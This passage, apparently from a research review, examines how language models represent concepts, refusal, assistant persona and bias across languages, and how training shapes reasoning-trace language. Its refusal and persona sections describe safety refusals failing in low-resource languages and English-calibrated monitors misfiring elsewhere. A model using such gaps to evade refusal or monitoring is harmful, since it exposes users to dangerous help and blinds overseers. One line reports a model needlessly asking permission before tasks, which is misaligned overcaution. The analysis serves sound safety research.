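Dividing by log 5, the largest possible value, puts the score between 0 and 1. Here are the scores of four imaginary features that are each active in 100 sequences:

| Where the feature is active | Score |
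|---|---|
| 100 French | 0 |
| 50 English, 50 German | 0.43 |
| 80 French, 5 in each other language | 0.48 |
| 20 in each language | 1 |

The score measures how widely a feature spreads over all five languages, so it can miss strong sharing between two of them. For example, a mostly French feature can score higher than one that English and German share equally.

In all four mixtures, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. The model without English showed the same pattern, peaking in layers 5 and 6. The researchers found a similar pattern in Llama 3.2 1B, apart from an unexplained jump in its last layer. Models with only four layers had similar scores in every layer, which suggests that a model needs enough layers for the three stages to separate.

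Some types of word didn't follow the pattern. When the models had to continue "J'ai bu une tasse" ("I drank a cup") with a preposition, they relied mainly on French features. The middle layers shared much more across languages when the missing word had real content, such as "seasons" after a list of the four seasons. Schut and colleagues found a similar split with the logit lens.

### Setting the answer language

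The last layers of these models contain a few features that are active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language but rarely in others. When the researchers turned off one language's features and added another's, using values from a translated prompt, the right word in the new language rose sharply in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. It usually didn't reach first place unless they also changed other features or searched for the best intervention strength, so these features influence the answer language but don't fully control it.

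The information that sets the answer language is present long before the last layers, so these layers often carry out a choice the model has already made. In the experiment by Dumas and colleagues, this information reached the hidden state at layer 12 of 32. The features in the last layers also draw directly on early features and on the prompt's tokens.

The choice of output language can occupy a small part of the hidden state. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) examines a task in which the model must infer from examples which language to translate into. At layer 30, a set of directions carried much of this rule. Swapping only those directions between prompts with different output languages made the model answer in the other prompt's language about two thirds of the time, while swapping everything else never did. Copying the directions into a new prompt was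 less effective, recovering 40.5% of the possible gain with 92 of the state's 4,096 dimensions.

Developers can also change the answer language by retraining only the last layers. *LinguaMap* reports that when Qwen-3-32B received English instructions for a mathematics problem in another language, it replied in the problem's language only 6.8% of the time. After the researchers retrained the last two layers on business exam questions with reasoning traces in the right language, the figure rose to 98.6%. Retraining randomly chosen layers instead raised it to 53.8% and reduced the accuracy of the answers to zero.

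The researchers retrained only the last two layers. The middle layers were frozen and receive nothing from the layers above, so their hidden states for the same prompt could not have changed. The researchers present the fact that these states stayed as similar across languages as before as evidence that the model's reasoning was intact, but their setup guaranteed this result. Accuracy on the mathematics problems still rose from 57.0% to 84.6%. Each word the last two layers produce becomes input for the rest of the trace, so retraining them can change the model's conclusion as well as its wording.

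### Right in the middle, wrong at the end

A model can have the right answer in its middle layers and still output a wrong one. *Lost in Multilinguality* (Wang, Adel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a Chinese question about the capital of Canada. In the middle layers of Llama-2, the logit lens shows "Ottawa" in English, but the model answers "多伦多" (Toronto).

Wang and colleagues tested the smallest Llama-2 and a small version of BLOOM on 2,619 facts, such as capitals and the fields people work in. Of the facts Llama-2 got right in English or French, it got 87% right in both, according to their overlap measure. For English and Chinese, the figure was 62%.

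To see what the middle layers share across languages, the researchers compared hidden states for pairs of questions in different languages. The two questions asked for the same fact, the same kind of fact about different things (the capitals of Canada and Spain), or unrelated facts. In Llama-2, states for unrelated facts became less similar from about layer 9 and states for the two capitals from layer 12, while states for the same fact stayed similar until layer 28. This pattern is better evidence than a high similarity score alone, because it suggests that the model first works out what kind of fact is needed and then the fact itself, in a form that doesn't depend much on the language.

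When Llama-2 answered correctly in English but wrongly in another language, the correct answer usually still rose in the ranking in the middle layers. The wrong answer overtook it only near the final layer. In one example, when asked in Spanish for the capital of the Netherlands, the model switched from Amsterdam to The Hague.

These rankings come from the raw logit lens, which favours English, so a high rank for "Ottawa" might overstate how firmly the model had settled on it. Wang and colleagues also replaced the last layer or two with a simple formula, of the same form as the tuned lens's correction, that estimates the final hidden state from an earlier one. They fitted a separate formula for each language, using only questions that the model had answered correctly. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama-2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM, so some facts were recoverable just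 before the end. But the net reduction in errors was only about 16% for Llama-2 and 15% for BLOOM. The remaining errors could come from missing knowledge, from earlier layers or from a late change that a simple formula can't repair.

Problems can also start in the first stage. The models in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* split Arabic words into many fragments. For example, the word for "the radar" became "al-r", "ad" and "ar". The first few layers had to put these fragments back together before they could represent a meaning. When the model trained on 90% English had to give the opposite of "men" in Arabic, it tended to repeat "men". A group of features for men and women was missing, though it was present in most other languages. Adding these features and weakening the ones that copied the word restored the right answer. The researchers grouped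 the features by hand and searched for the intervention strength that worked best, so the repair shows a possible cause but not how often it matters.

Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, trace inconsistent answers across languages to the middle layers. They gave multiple-choice questions to three sizes each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, and used the logit lens at several layers to compare the probability of the answers in the question's language with that of their English translations. English dominated the middle layers of the smaller models, but in the larger ones the question's language became stronger, for example from layer 22 in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

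In many of the tests, the further a language stayed from English in the middle layers, the less the model's answers in it agreed with its answers in other languages. For all three Qwen models, the correlation was −0.9 on common-sense questions, but that test covered only ten languages. On reading questions in 122 languages, it was 0.0 for the largest Qwen. A lack of training data might also both keep a language further from English and make the model less accurate in it, which would produce a correlation without the distance causing the inaccuracy.

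Lim and colleagues therefore steered the models towards English, using the average difference between the hidden states for the same questions in English and in another language. This made the smallest Gemma's answers more accurate and more consistent with its English answers, while steering in the opposite direction made them worse. The method helped larger models less. In the largest Qwen, steering towards English could raise consistency while lowering accuracy on two of the three tests.

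Lim and colleagues' finding that larger models drift away from a shared space and Anthropic's finding that the larger of two models shares more features can both be true, because the studies measured different things. Lim and colleagues treated closeness to English words as a sign of sharing, while Anthropic counted features that respond to the same content in several languages. A larger model could have more of these common features and also represent the words of each language more strongly.

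### From shared concepts to shared decisions

A model that represents a question identically in every language can still decide differently if the language also influences the decision in its later layers. The experiments with translations and opposites don't rule this out, because the right answer to "the opposite of small" means the same in every language. The language is irrelevant to choosing the right concept in these tasks, but it can be relevant in a moral dilemma or a question of taste.

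*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* includes one small case of this kind, in which Llama 3.2 1B completed the sentence "The best dish is" in different languages. The features again became more multilingual in the middle layers and less so towards the end, but the model named foods that fitted each language. Perhaps it represented "best" and "dish" in a shared form and used the language as a clue to whose cuisine to consider. In the paternity dispute, the language could similarly be a clue to whose values to apply.

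A model may not even use similar features to reach the same answer in different languages. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (Bogdanov and Huang, 2026) tested this with school mathematics problems in six languages. It kept only the problems that a model solved correctly in all six and described each hidden state by its 128 most active features. Gemma 3 shared 87% to 96% of these features between languages, whereas Llama 3.2 shared 4% to 6%. Two Qwen3 models started at 11% to 15% and reached 50% to 62% in deeper layers. Because the study matched positions in the traces by counting back from the end, some low figures may come from comparing different steps of an argument. Even so, Llama's results suggest that a model can reach the same answer in six languages with little overlap in its features.

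Bogdanov and Huang then trained a second version of their tool to find features that respond alike across languages. This increased the measured similarity at nearly every layer. To check whether the features were interchangeable, they swapped the values of shared features between traces in different languages and measured how much the model's next-token prediction changed. Swapping the new features caused less disruption per feature than swapping the original ones at all 25 layers tested in the Qwen models. This was true at only 7 of 17 layers in Llama and none of 16 in Gemma, so in those two models greater similarity did not reliably make the features easier to exchange.

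Even if features were interchangeable between languages, they would account for only part of a decision. Most of the patching experiments measure the next word, while a judgment on the paternity dispute may follow hundreds of words of reasoning. Small differences in how the late layers express an idea could lead that reasoning to different considerations. *Bridge Routing Heads* (2026) extends patching across languages to questions that require two linked facts. Answering these is closer to reasoning, but each question still has one right answer.

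A comparable test for moral judgments would copy a hidden state from the Chinese version of a dilemma into the English version, before the model writes any reasoning, and check whether the verdict changes to match the Chinese one. If it did, the language would already have affected the judgment inside the model. If the verdict changed only after the model had written some Chinese reasoning, that reasoning would be the more likely cause.

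*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) also reports little behavioural evidence of a shared value structure behind models' moral decisions in six languages. Care for others, which psychologists often describe as a concern people share across cultures, did not significantly predict the models' decisions in any of the six.

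## Are refusal, character and bias represented alike in every language?

A model has to decide whether to help with a dangerous request, and whether to answer as a helpful assistant or as a character the user has asked it to play, such as an alien. Researchers look for the tendency to refuse or to play a character in the model's hidden states, usually as a direction, and can then check whether the direction for refusing is the same in Thai as in English. If it is, tools built in English to read or adjust hidden states should also work in Thai.

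### Comparing two directions

To find a direction for refusal, researchers run a model on many harmful and many harmless requests and record a hidden state at the end of each one. They average the states in each group and subtract:

*d* = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

Details that vary within a group, such as the topic of a single request, mostly average out, leaving the differences between the two groups. In a safety-trained model, these should include the tendency to refuse, but they also include any other systematic difference, such as the style of the requests.

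Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions line up. The calculation multiplies their matching numbers, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of both directions:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

The result is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. With thousands of dimensions, two random directions nearly always score close to 0, so even 0.4 is far higher than expected by chance.

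Suppose a hidden state has only two numbers, and a model has these averages in English and two other languages:

| Language | Harmless average | Harmful average | Direction | Length | Cosine with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (2, 2) | (10, 8) | (8, 6) | 10 | 1 |
| Language A | (−2, −2) | (2, 1) | (4, 3) | 5 | 1 |
| Language B | (2, 2) | (2, 12) | (0, 10) | 10 | 0.6 |

A safety tool might score each state by its position along the English direction. Harmless English requests average 2.8 and harmful ones 12.8, so the developers set the alarm threshold halfway, at 7.8. In Language A, harmful requests average 2.2, so the tool would miss most of them even though the language's direction is parallel to the English one. In Language B, harmful requests average 8.8, just above the threshold, despite the much lower cosine. Cosine similarity doesn't measure how long a direction is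 or where the states start, and either can matter more than the angle.

### Refusal in 14 languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, machine-translated English requests into 13 languages and gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 572 harmful requests in each language. The models complied with 0.4% to 9.6% of the harmful requests in English, and with more in most other languages. Llama 3.1 complied with 29% in Korean, and the three models complied with 57% to 83% in Yoruba.

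The researchers computed refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests per language and found them roughly parallel. When they steered Gemma 2 by adding the English direction to its hidden states, compliance fell to 0% in most languages, and the German and Thai directions worked about as well. Interventions that reduced refusal also carried over between languages. These results are evidence against each language having its own refusal mechanism, since a direction computed from Thai requests should then have little effect on answers in Polish.

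Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, found similar transfer in models that can act through software tools. In Llama 3.1, a direction computed from five other languages reduced harmful tool use in Arabic by 22 percentage points.

If the refusal direction is shared, something else must explain why the models comply with harmful requests more often outside English. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models' internal states for harmful and harmless requests are less clearly separated in other languages. They measured this with the silhouette score, which is close to 1 when two groups are far apart and close to 0 when they overlap. In Llama 3.1, the score was 0.50 for English and 0.22 to 0.24 for German, Thai and Chinese. But the difference was small in Gemma 2, and in the other two models Yoruba scored higher than German even though the models complied far more often in Yoruba,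 so poor separation can be only part of the explanation.

One step in the method also makes parallel directions more likely. Before computing each direction, the researchers removed harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse. This is a reasonable way to isolate refusal, but it means the directions leave out the requests on which safety training failed.

### Languages with little safety training

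Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The model complied with 5% of harmful requests in English, 25% in Belarusian, 88% in Bashkir and 92% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction reduced compliance to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik.

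Transfer also depended on which language the direction came from. The Belarusian direction affected refusals in most of the languages tested, much as the English one did. The Bashkir and Tajik directions had no reliable effect in any language, including their own, probably because the model almost never refuses in Bashkir. The difference between its average states for harmful and harmless Bashkir requests may therefore mostly reflect what the requests are about rather than refusal.

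Ivanova took the English direction from layer 30, where the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to it, with a cosine of −0.01. The two lined up better around layers 35 to 40, while the best match for Tajik was around layers 20 to 25. Comparing directions at a single layer can therefore miss a similarity at other layers. These results come from one model and machine translations, which Ivanova checked using Russian, Turkish and Farsi rather than native knowledge of the three languages.

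Native speakers were more involved in Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They corrected harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili and wrote versions that fitted local culture. The researchers then measured how much of the English refusal direction each language retained:

retained share = cosine × (length of the local direction / length of the English direction)

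Swahili in Llama retained 27%, with a cosine of 0.46 and a direction about 59% as long as the English one. In the other 11 pairings of language and model in the main results, the cosine was between −0.15 and 0.14 for the literal translations, and the model retained less than 10%. These figures imply directions roughly 30% to 60% as long as the English ones, so most of the loss comes from the angle. Cultural wording doesn't explain the loss, because the literal and localised requests gave almost identical directions. The researchers examined only the hidden states, not the models' replies, so the figures don't show how often the models would have refused.

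Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, reach a more hopeful conclusion from 23 languages. On average, their three models refused 88% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages and 44% in six low-resource ones. The researchers computed one direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in the others. In most languages, a random harmful request outscored a random harmless one more than 85% of the time. The models therefore often had usable information about harm even when they complied.

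The scores as a whole were lower in low-resource languages, as in Language A, so fewer harmful requests reached the level at which the models usually refuse. One or two harmful and harmless examples in the local language were often enough to set a better threshold for a classifier. Steering could also restore refusals, but it had to be stronger in low-resource languages, and the models still answered some harmful requests. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* similarly describes a refusal mechanism that exists but fails to activate in Yoruba, Igbo, Igala and Hausa.

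The results of Oppong and colleagues and Aziz and colleagues are hard to reconcile fully. A direction can separate harmful from harmless requests even if its cosine with the local direction is small, as long as scores vary little within each group. But a negative cosine, such as the −0.15 for Amharic in Llama, means that harmful requests score lower on average than harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues instead found separation well above chance in every low-resource language, including Amharic. The two studies used different requests and layers, and Aziz and colleagues combined ten languages instead of using English alone. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

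### The assistant in 31 languages

Researchers compute directions for character traits in much the same way. *Persona vectors* describes directions for evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and a tendency to make things up. Developers can use these directions to monitor a model's personality. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) covers 240 traits, including "dramatic" and "acerbic", and computes each direction by comparing a model's answers when instructions encourage the trait with its answers when they discourage it. The paper focuses mainly on a direction from role-playing towards the model's default character, the assistant.

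Its results were for English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the procedure in 31 languages with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. They asked the model 50 questions, such as how to maintain friendships, first without a role and then in 30 roles, including an alien, a doctor and a shaman. A second model judged the role-played answers, and the researchers kept only those it judged fully in character. The assistant direction is the average hidden state over the answers without a role minus the average over the role-played ones.

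If the assistant were the same character in every language, these directions should be nearly identical. Their cosine with the English direction ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. It was higher for languages with more text in Common Crawl, with a rank correlation of 0.774:

| Languages, by share of web pages | Mean cosine with English | Role-played answers fully in character |
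|---|---|---|
| 11 high-resource | 0.846 | 82% |
| 10 medium-resource | 0.777 | 68% |
| 9 low-resource | 0.577 | 38% |

Some of the difference could be noise, since each run produces different answers. The directions from two English runs had a cosine of 0.969, and those from two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886. If the noise in each run is independent and the underlying direction is the same in both languages, the cosine between an English run and a Swahili run should be about 0.93, the square root of 0.969 × 0.886. Dividing by 0.93 to correct for noise would raise the cosine between the English and Swahili directions only from 0.378 to about 0.41.

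Yoo and colleagues also checked whether the smaller number of usable answers in low-resource languages explained the pattern. They recomputed the directions from all the answers, including those out of character, so that every language had the same number. The correlation with web text stayed at 0.774. But Qwen3 also seems to be worse at playing roles in some languages, and using all the answers doesn't fix that. If it barely changes character in Swahili, subtracting the role-played average from the default one will give a weak direction, however many answers are used.

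How text is split into tokens may also contribute. Languages that need more tokens per character had directions less like the English one, with a rank correlation of −0.875. Web text and token counts both still predicted similarity when included in the same regression. Cutting the default answers to the same length made little difference to related measurements of the default state. A second method of computing the assistant direction gave the same order of language groups but higher cosines with English (0.92, 0.86 and 0.71), so the ranking is more reliable than the exact values.

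Another weakness is that an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, translated all the roles and questions, and no native speakers checked the translations. Poor translations into Swahili or Burmese could lower the similarity even if the assistant's character were the same. The AI judge might also be less reliable in those languages. The relationship with web text also appeared in Gemma 2 27B (0.834) and, more weakly, in Llama 3.3 70B (0.482), but any translation errors would affect those models too.

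The assistant directions still seem to have much in common across languages. The researchers used a method related to the logit lens to estimate which words each direction makes the model more likely to produce. The first word selected was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 languages, and "activities", "actions" or "subsidies" in four more.

The exception was Chinese, where the first result was "mitig", a fragment of words like "mitigate". Chinese is one of the most common languages on the web, yet its direction had a cosine of only 0.62 with the English one. Its average cosine with the directions of the other 29 languages was 0.51, while those directions averaged 0.785 with one another. The Chinese direction was the longest, at 28.3 compared with 23.2 for English, so the assistant and the roles were further apart in Chinese than in any other language.

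Alibaba probably trained Qwen3 on more Chinese text than Common Crawl figures suggest, which may explain the direction's length but not its unusual angle. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant has an extra element of rule-following, perhaps because Qwen3 models learn to avoid politically sensitive topics in Chinese. As evidence, they cite "adherence", which is among the words most associated with the direction. But the list also includes several unrelated words, and they didn't test the explanation directly.

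### A threshold that fits only English

Differences in starting point affect activation capping, a safeguard described in *The Assistant Axis*. It keeps a model in its assistant character by raising any hidden state that falls below a threshold on the assistant direction. Yoo and colleagues compared the model's average default state in each language with a threshold calibrated in English, and only the English average was above it. The safeguard would therefore change the average default state in the 30 other languages, most strongly in low-resource ones, even when no one had asked the model to play a role.

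The choice of direction made much less difference to steering. The researchers gave the model role-play prompts designed to draw out harmful answers in nine languages. Without steering, it gave clearly harmful help 51% of the time. Steering strongly towards the assistant reduced this to 23%. At one lower strength, the language's own direction reduced harmful help by 1.8 percentage points more than the English direction. At the other strengths, the advantage was too uncertain to establish. When the researchers steered away from the assistant, the two directions differed by an average of 2.1 points.

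The geometry suggests why steering can work when the threshold fails. Moving a state one unit along the English direction also moves it along the local direction, by the cosine of the angle between the two. At the average cosine of 0.743, about three quarters of the push carries over, and a stronger push can compensate for the rest. But if the states in a language start lower, a threshold set in English will flag ordinary answers as unusual, even if the two directions are parallel. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a monitor calibrated in English will work in another language.

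### Neurons linked to social bias

A direction can involve every number in a hidden state. Researchers can also check whether the same neurons, the individual units inside each layer, contribute to a behaviour in different languages. Gamboa, Feng and Lee (2026) did this for stereotypes in English, Chinese, German and Filipino in *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models*. They tested versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Olmo 3 with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

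One prompt asked the models to fill the blank in "___ are always too sensitive about things". The researchers compared the probability of "Women", the stereotyped answer, with that of "Men". They then estimated how the gap would change if one neuron's activity rose from zero to its usual level in 20 steps. A neuron that widened the gap in favour of the stereotype got a high score. For each language, they added up each neuron's scores over many prompts and kept the 500 highest-scoring neurons.

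To check the method, the researchers switched off neurons it had selected and tested the models on separate questions that left out the information needed to answer them. A biased model picks the stereotyped answer instead of saying that the answer is unknown. On a scale where 0 means no overall lean towards stereotypes and 1 is the maximum, the bias score fell from 0.47 to 0.07 in Llama, from 0.60 to 0.47 in Gemma and from 0.39 to 0.29 in Olmo. The neurons therefore affect biased answers, but switching them off also lowered Llama's accuracy on general knowledge questions from 53% to 43%, so they affect more than bias.

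The overlap between two languages is the share of their 500 neurons that appear on both lists. It ranged from 6.6% (33 neurons) for Chinese and Filipino in Olmo to 30.6% (153 neurons) for Chinese and English in Llama. Gamboa and colleagues conclude that the models encode bias largely separately in each language, but more similarly in high-resource ones.

The overlap is low, but much higher than chance. The models have about 350,000 to 460,000 neurons, so two random lists of 500 would usually share one neuron or none. The selected neurons are concentrated in the last layers, which raises the overlap expected by chance. But even if all of Llama's came from its last two layers, which contain about 29,000 neurons, two random lists drawn from those layers would overlap by less than 2%.

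The differences may also arise because these neurons are in the last layers, which help put meanings into words. A neuron there that makes "Women" more likely in English may have no effect on the corresponding Chinese word, even if both answers come from the same stereotype earlier in the model. The method would then find different neurons in each language even though the bias is the same.

The Filipino prompts covered only gender and sexual orientation, while the others also covered religion, age, nationality, disability and social class. The neurons for different kinds of bias overlapped by 11.4% to 80.8%, so some of the low overlap with Filipino could come from differences in the kinds of bias tested rather than in language.

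Neuron overlap can show that some of the same neurons strongly influence stereotypes in two languages, but not that the languages have nothing else in common. A neuron ranked 501st counts as absent even if its influence is nearly equal to the 500th neuron's, and different neurons can push the hidden states in the same direction. A shared neuron also may not play the same role in both languages. Switching off the neurons found in one language and measuring the bias in another would be a stronger test of sharing.

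### Shared directions and different decisions

The evidence for a partly shared refusal mechanism is strongest in languages where the models have had effective safety training, because a direction from one of these languages changes behaviour in the others. The evidence is mixed for languages such as Bashkir and Amharic. Poor translations, the choice of layer and weak safety training could each make a shared mechanism look separate. The assistant directions are far more alike across languages than chance would produce, but not alike enough for a single English threshold to work in every language.

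Even when two languages share a direction, the model can start from a different point along it in each. This might explain the paternity dispute, if the model represents equality and loyalty alike in English and Chinese but starts closer to loyalty when it reasons in Chinese. This is a conjecture because these studies measured refusal, character and stereotypes, not the values behind a moral verdict.

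## Which language models reason in, and what it costs to change it

A reasoning trace is ordinary text, so researchers can see which language it is in without the probes that hidden states require. Most openly available reasoning models usually reason in English, whatever language the user writes in. For example, a model asked a question in Swahili may write several pages of reasoning in English before answering in Swahili.

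### English traces and local answers

Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, measured which languages four of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b reason in, using mathematics and science questions in ten languages. They removed formulas and code from each text, split the rest into sentences and ran a language identifier on every sentence. The reasoning traces were mostly in English for every model on every test, while the final answers tended to be in the language of the question. The answers were in that language less often for harder mathematics. Measurement error may explain part of that drop, because only 46% to 61% of the text in the harder sets was natural language and the identifier can mistake variable names for English.

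Other studies give exact shares for particular languages. Qi, Chen and colleagues (*When Models Reason in Your Language*, 2025) gave competition mathematics problems to a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its larger model R1. Jinnai (*Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages*, 2026) counted reasoning traces in Japanese from the smaller Qwen3-8B. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, 2026) looked for Greek traces from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA models.

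| Model | Language of the question | Traces in that language | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Arabic | 0% | *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | French | 3% | Qi and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Japanese | 9% | Qi and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Spanish | 78% | Qi and colleagues |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Russian | Nearly 100% | Qi and colleagues |
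| Qwen3-8B | Japanese | 33–43% | Jinnai |
| Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA models | Greek | 0 of 1,000 | Kirouane and Petrocheilos |

The first five rows are the most striking because the prompts told those models to reason in the language of the question. DeepSeek's model followed this instruction for Russian questions but almost never for French ones. When asked a question in Japanese, it reasoned in Chinese 80% of the time. The Qwen model that never reasoned in Arabic still answered in the language of the question at least 90% of the time in all eight languages tested, even on the hardest problems.

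Some traces also mix languages. DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero sometimes combined English and Chinese. *Cross-lingual Self-Consistency for Multilingual Reasoning with Language Models* (2026) describes a more orderly pattern, in which a model reasons about a Spanish question in English, sometimes reasons a little more in Spanish, and then answers in Spanish.

The language a model reasons in can also change with the difficulty of the problem. *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model that was told to use Bengali. The model did so in 97.9% of its traces on the easiest problems but in only 1.6% at the next level of difficulty, where its answers were no longer in Bengali either. Yet its accuracy rose slightly, from 47.5% to 50.9%, on problems that should have been harder. The same switch occurred in Swahili, where accuracy rose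 from 4.5% to 35.7%. A test that uses only easy questions could therefore mislead readers about which language a model reasons in on harder ones.

### How training pulls a trace into English

Models learn to reason partly from worked solutions, most of which are in English. When Jinnai wanted to train a model to reason in Japanese, there was so little Japanese material in mathematics and programming that another model had to translate problems and reasoning traces from English.

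Developers also use reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developer's account of how it trained R1 and R1-Zero, uses a method called GRPO that compares attempts at the same question. Each attempt gets a reward *r* and an advantage *A*:

*A* = (*r* − average reward in the group) / (standard deviation of the rewards in the group)

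Training then raises the probability of tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in attempts with a negative one. For R1-Zero, the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct and in the right format.

Such a reward can favour English without mentioning language. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a Ukrainian problem. It reasons in Ukrainian six times and gets two right, and it reasons in English twice and gets both right. With one point for a correct answer, the average reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation:

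| Attempts | Advantage with a reward for correctness | Advantage with an added reward for Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|
| 2 in Ukrainian, correct | +1 | +1.73 |
| 4 in Ukrainian, wrong | −1 | −0.58 |
| 2 in English, correct | +1 | −0.58 |

Under the correctness reward, the advantages of the Ukrainian attempts add up to −2 and those of the English attempts to +2. The next round will probably contain more English, so more English attempts can earn rewards.

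*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) reports this in real training and calls it cross-lingual collapse. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 3B with GRPO on school mathematics problems in Ukrainian. Most of the switch happened between about steps 100 and 250. By the end, the share of Ukrainian words in the model's output had fallen from 83% to 0.3%, while accuracy had risen from 54% to 71%.

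The researchers attribute such gains to the switch into English. But when they trained the same model on Thai problems, it kept 84% of its words in Thai and still gained 16 points, almost as much as the 17 it gained in Ukrainian. Much of the improvement may therefore come from the training itself. The amount of available text also doesn't fully predict which languages a model stops using, since a small Qwen model did the opposite, keeping Ukrainian and losing Thai.

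Harder problems made a collapse more likely. The Qwen model kept 94% of its words in Korean when trained on school problems, but only 14.5% when the researchers added harder ones. Accuracy on a separate, harder test rose from 27% to 47%.

### Rewards for keeping to one language

To make R1's traces more readable, DeepSeek added a second reward, the share of words in the trace that are in the target language:

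language reward = words in the target language / all words

The last column of the Ukrainian example shows the effect of adding this to the reward for correctness. A correct English attempt now gets one point, the same as a wrong Ukrainian attempt, and training discourages both. This protects Ukrainian but gives up some of what the model could have learned from its correct English solutions.

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that the language reward slightly reduced performance. In a separate test, mathematics results were comparable with and without the reward, and programming results were slightly worse with it. The loss was more noticeable for Llama in Ukrainian, where the reward kept the model using Ukrainian but reduced the gain in accuracy.

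Two other remedies also kept about 80% of the words in Ukrainian. One made the model's word choices less random during training, so that it produced English less often, and accuracy ended at 64% to 66%. The other trained the model on a mix of Ukrainian, Korean, Chinese and English problems, and accuracy ended at 64%. Both results were below the collapsed model's 71% but well above the starting point.

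A language reward can work only if some of the model's attempts are in the target language. Jinnai rewarded Qwen3-8B for reasoning in Japanese, after a short warm-up on Japanese traces. Only 6 of 192 sampled traces contained Japanese after 4,000 steps, and the same number did after 15,000. A version of the model with further pretraining on Japanese text reached 100% within a few hundred steps.

The Greek experiment had the opposite result. Kirouane and Petrocheilos first trained their models on Greek traces, then applied reinforcement learning to one of them, rewarding accuracy but not the use of Greek. Its traces stayed in Greek 98.2% of the time. This fits how GRPO works, because a model that hardly ever tries English produces almost no successful English attempts for GRPO to reinforce.

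### Setting the language and checking it

The simplest way to choose a reasoning language is to ask for it. *Beyond Input Understanding* (2026) uses the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation, to ask the model to always think in a given language. The request is translated into that language. Models often ignore such instructions, as the French and Arabic results show.

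Writing the first words of the trace for the model works better. Qi and colleagues translated a sentence saying that the model would start thinking in the user's language, as requested, and placed it directly after the marker that opens the trace. For DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model, this raised the share of traces in the requested language from 46% to 98% on competition problems.

Developers can also fine-tune a model, or train it further on examples of the behaviour they want. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used about 59,000 examples with reasoning traces, nearly all of them synthetic. For many of these, they had a commercial model solve each problem from scratch in Greek and kept the trace only if the answer was right. They found that direct translations of English reasoning tended to turn into tidy summaries, without the false starts and corrections of real problem-solving. After training,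 the models reasoned in the language of the question about 98% of the time.

Fine-tuning can make the choice of language hard to reverse. When explicitly asked to think in English, the Greek models did so less than half the time. Jinnai's model reasoned in Japanese even when the whole task was in English. During reinforcement learning, it also developed a habit of asking whether it had permission to solve the problem, and 85% of its traces opened this way.

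Researchers check compliance in different ways, so their percentages are not directly comparable. Kirouane and Petrocheilos removed code and formulas and required at least 90% of the remaining letters to be Greek. *Beyond Input Understanding* counts a trace only if a language detector returns the requested language and no other. Jinnai counted a trace as Japanese if it contained at least one character of hiragana, a script used only in Japanese. An English trace that quotes a few Japanese words from the question would pass, so the 33% to 43% for Qwen3-8B may overstate how often it reasoned in Japanese.

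### The cost in accuracy

Qi and colleagues tested six models in 11 languages, with and without the translated opening. These are the averages for the two largest, each with 32 billion parameters:

| Model | Questions | Traces in the requested language | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Competition mathematics | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Advanced science | 42.3% → 96.6% | 40.3% → 33.4% |
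| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | School mathematics | 94.0% → 98.8% | 70.2% → 71.7% |
| Skywork-OR1 | Competition mathematics | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% |
| Skywork-OR1 | Advanced science | 32.8% → 94.7% | 53.6% → 39.8% |
| Skywork-OR1 | School mathematics | 83.1% → 98.6% | 75.4% → 71.9% |

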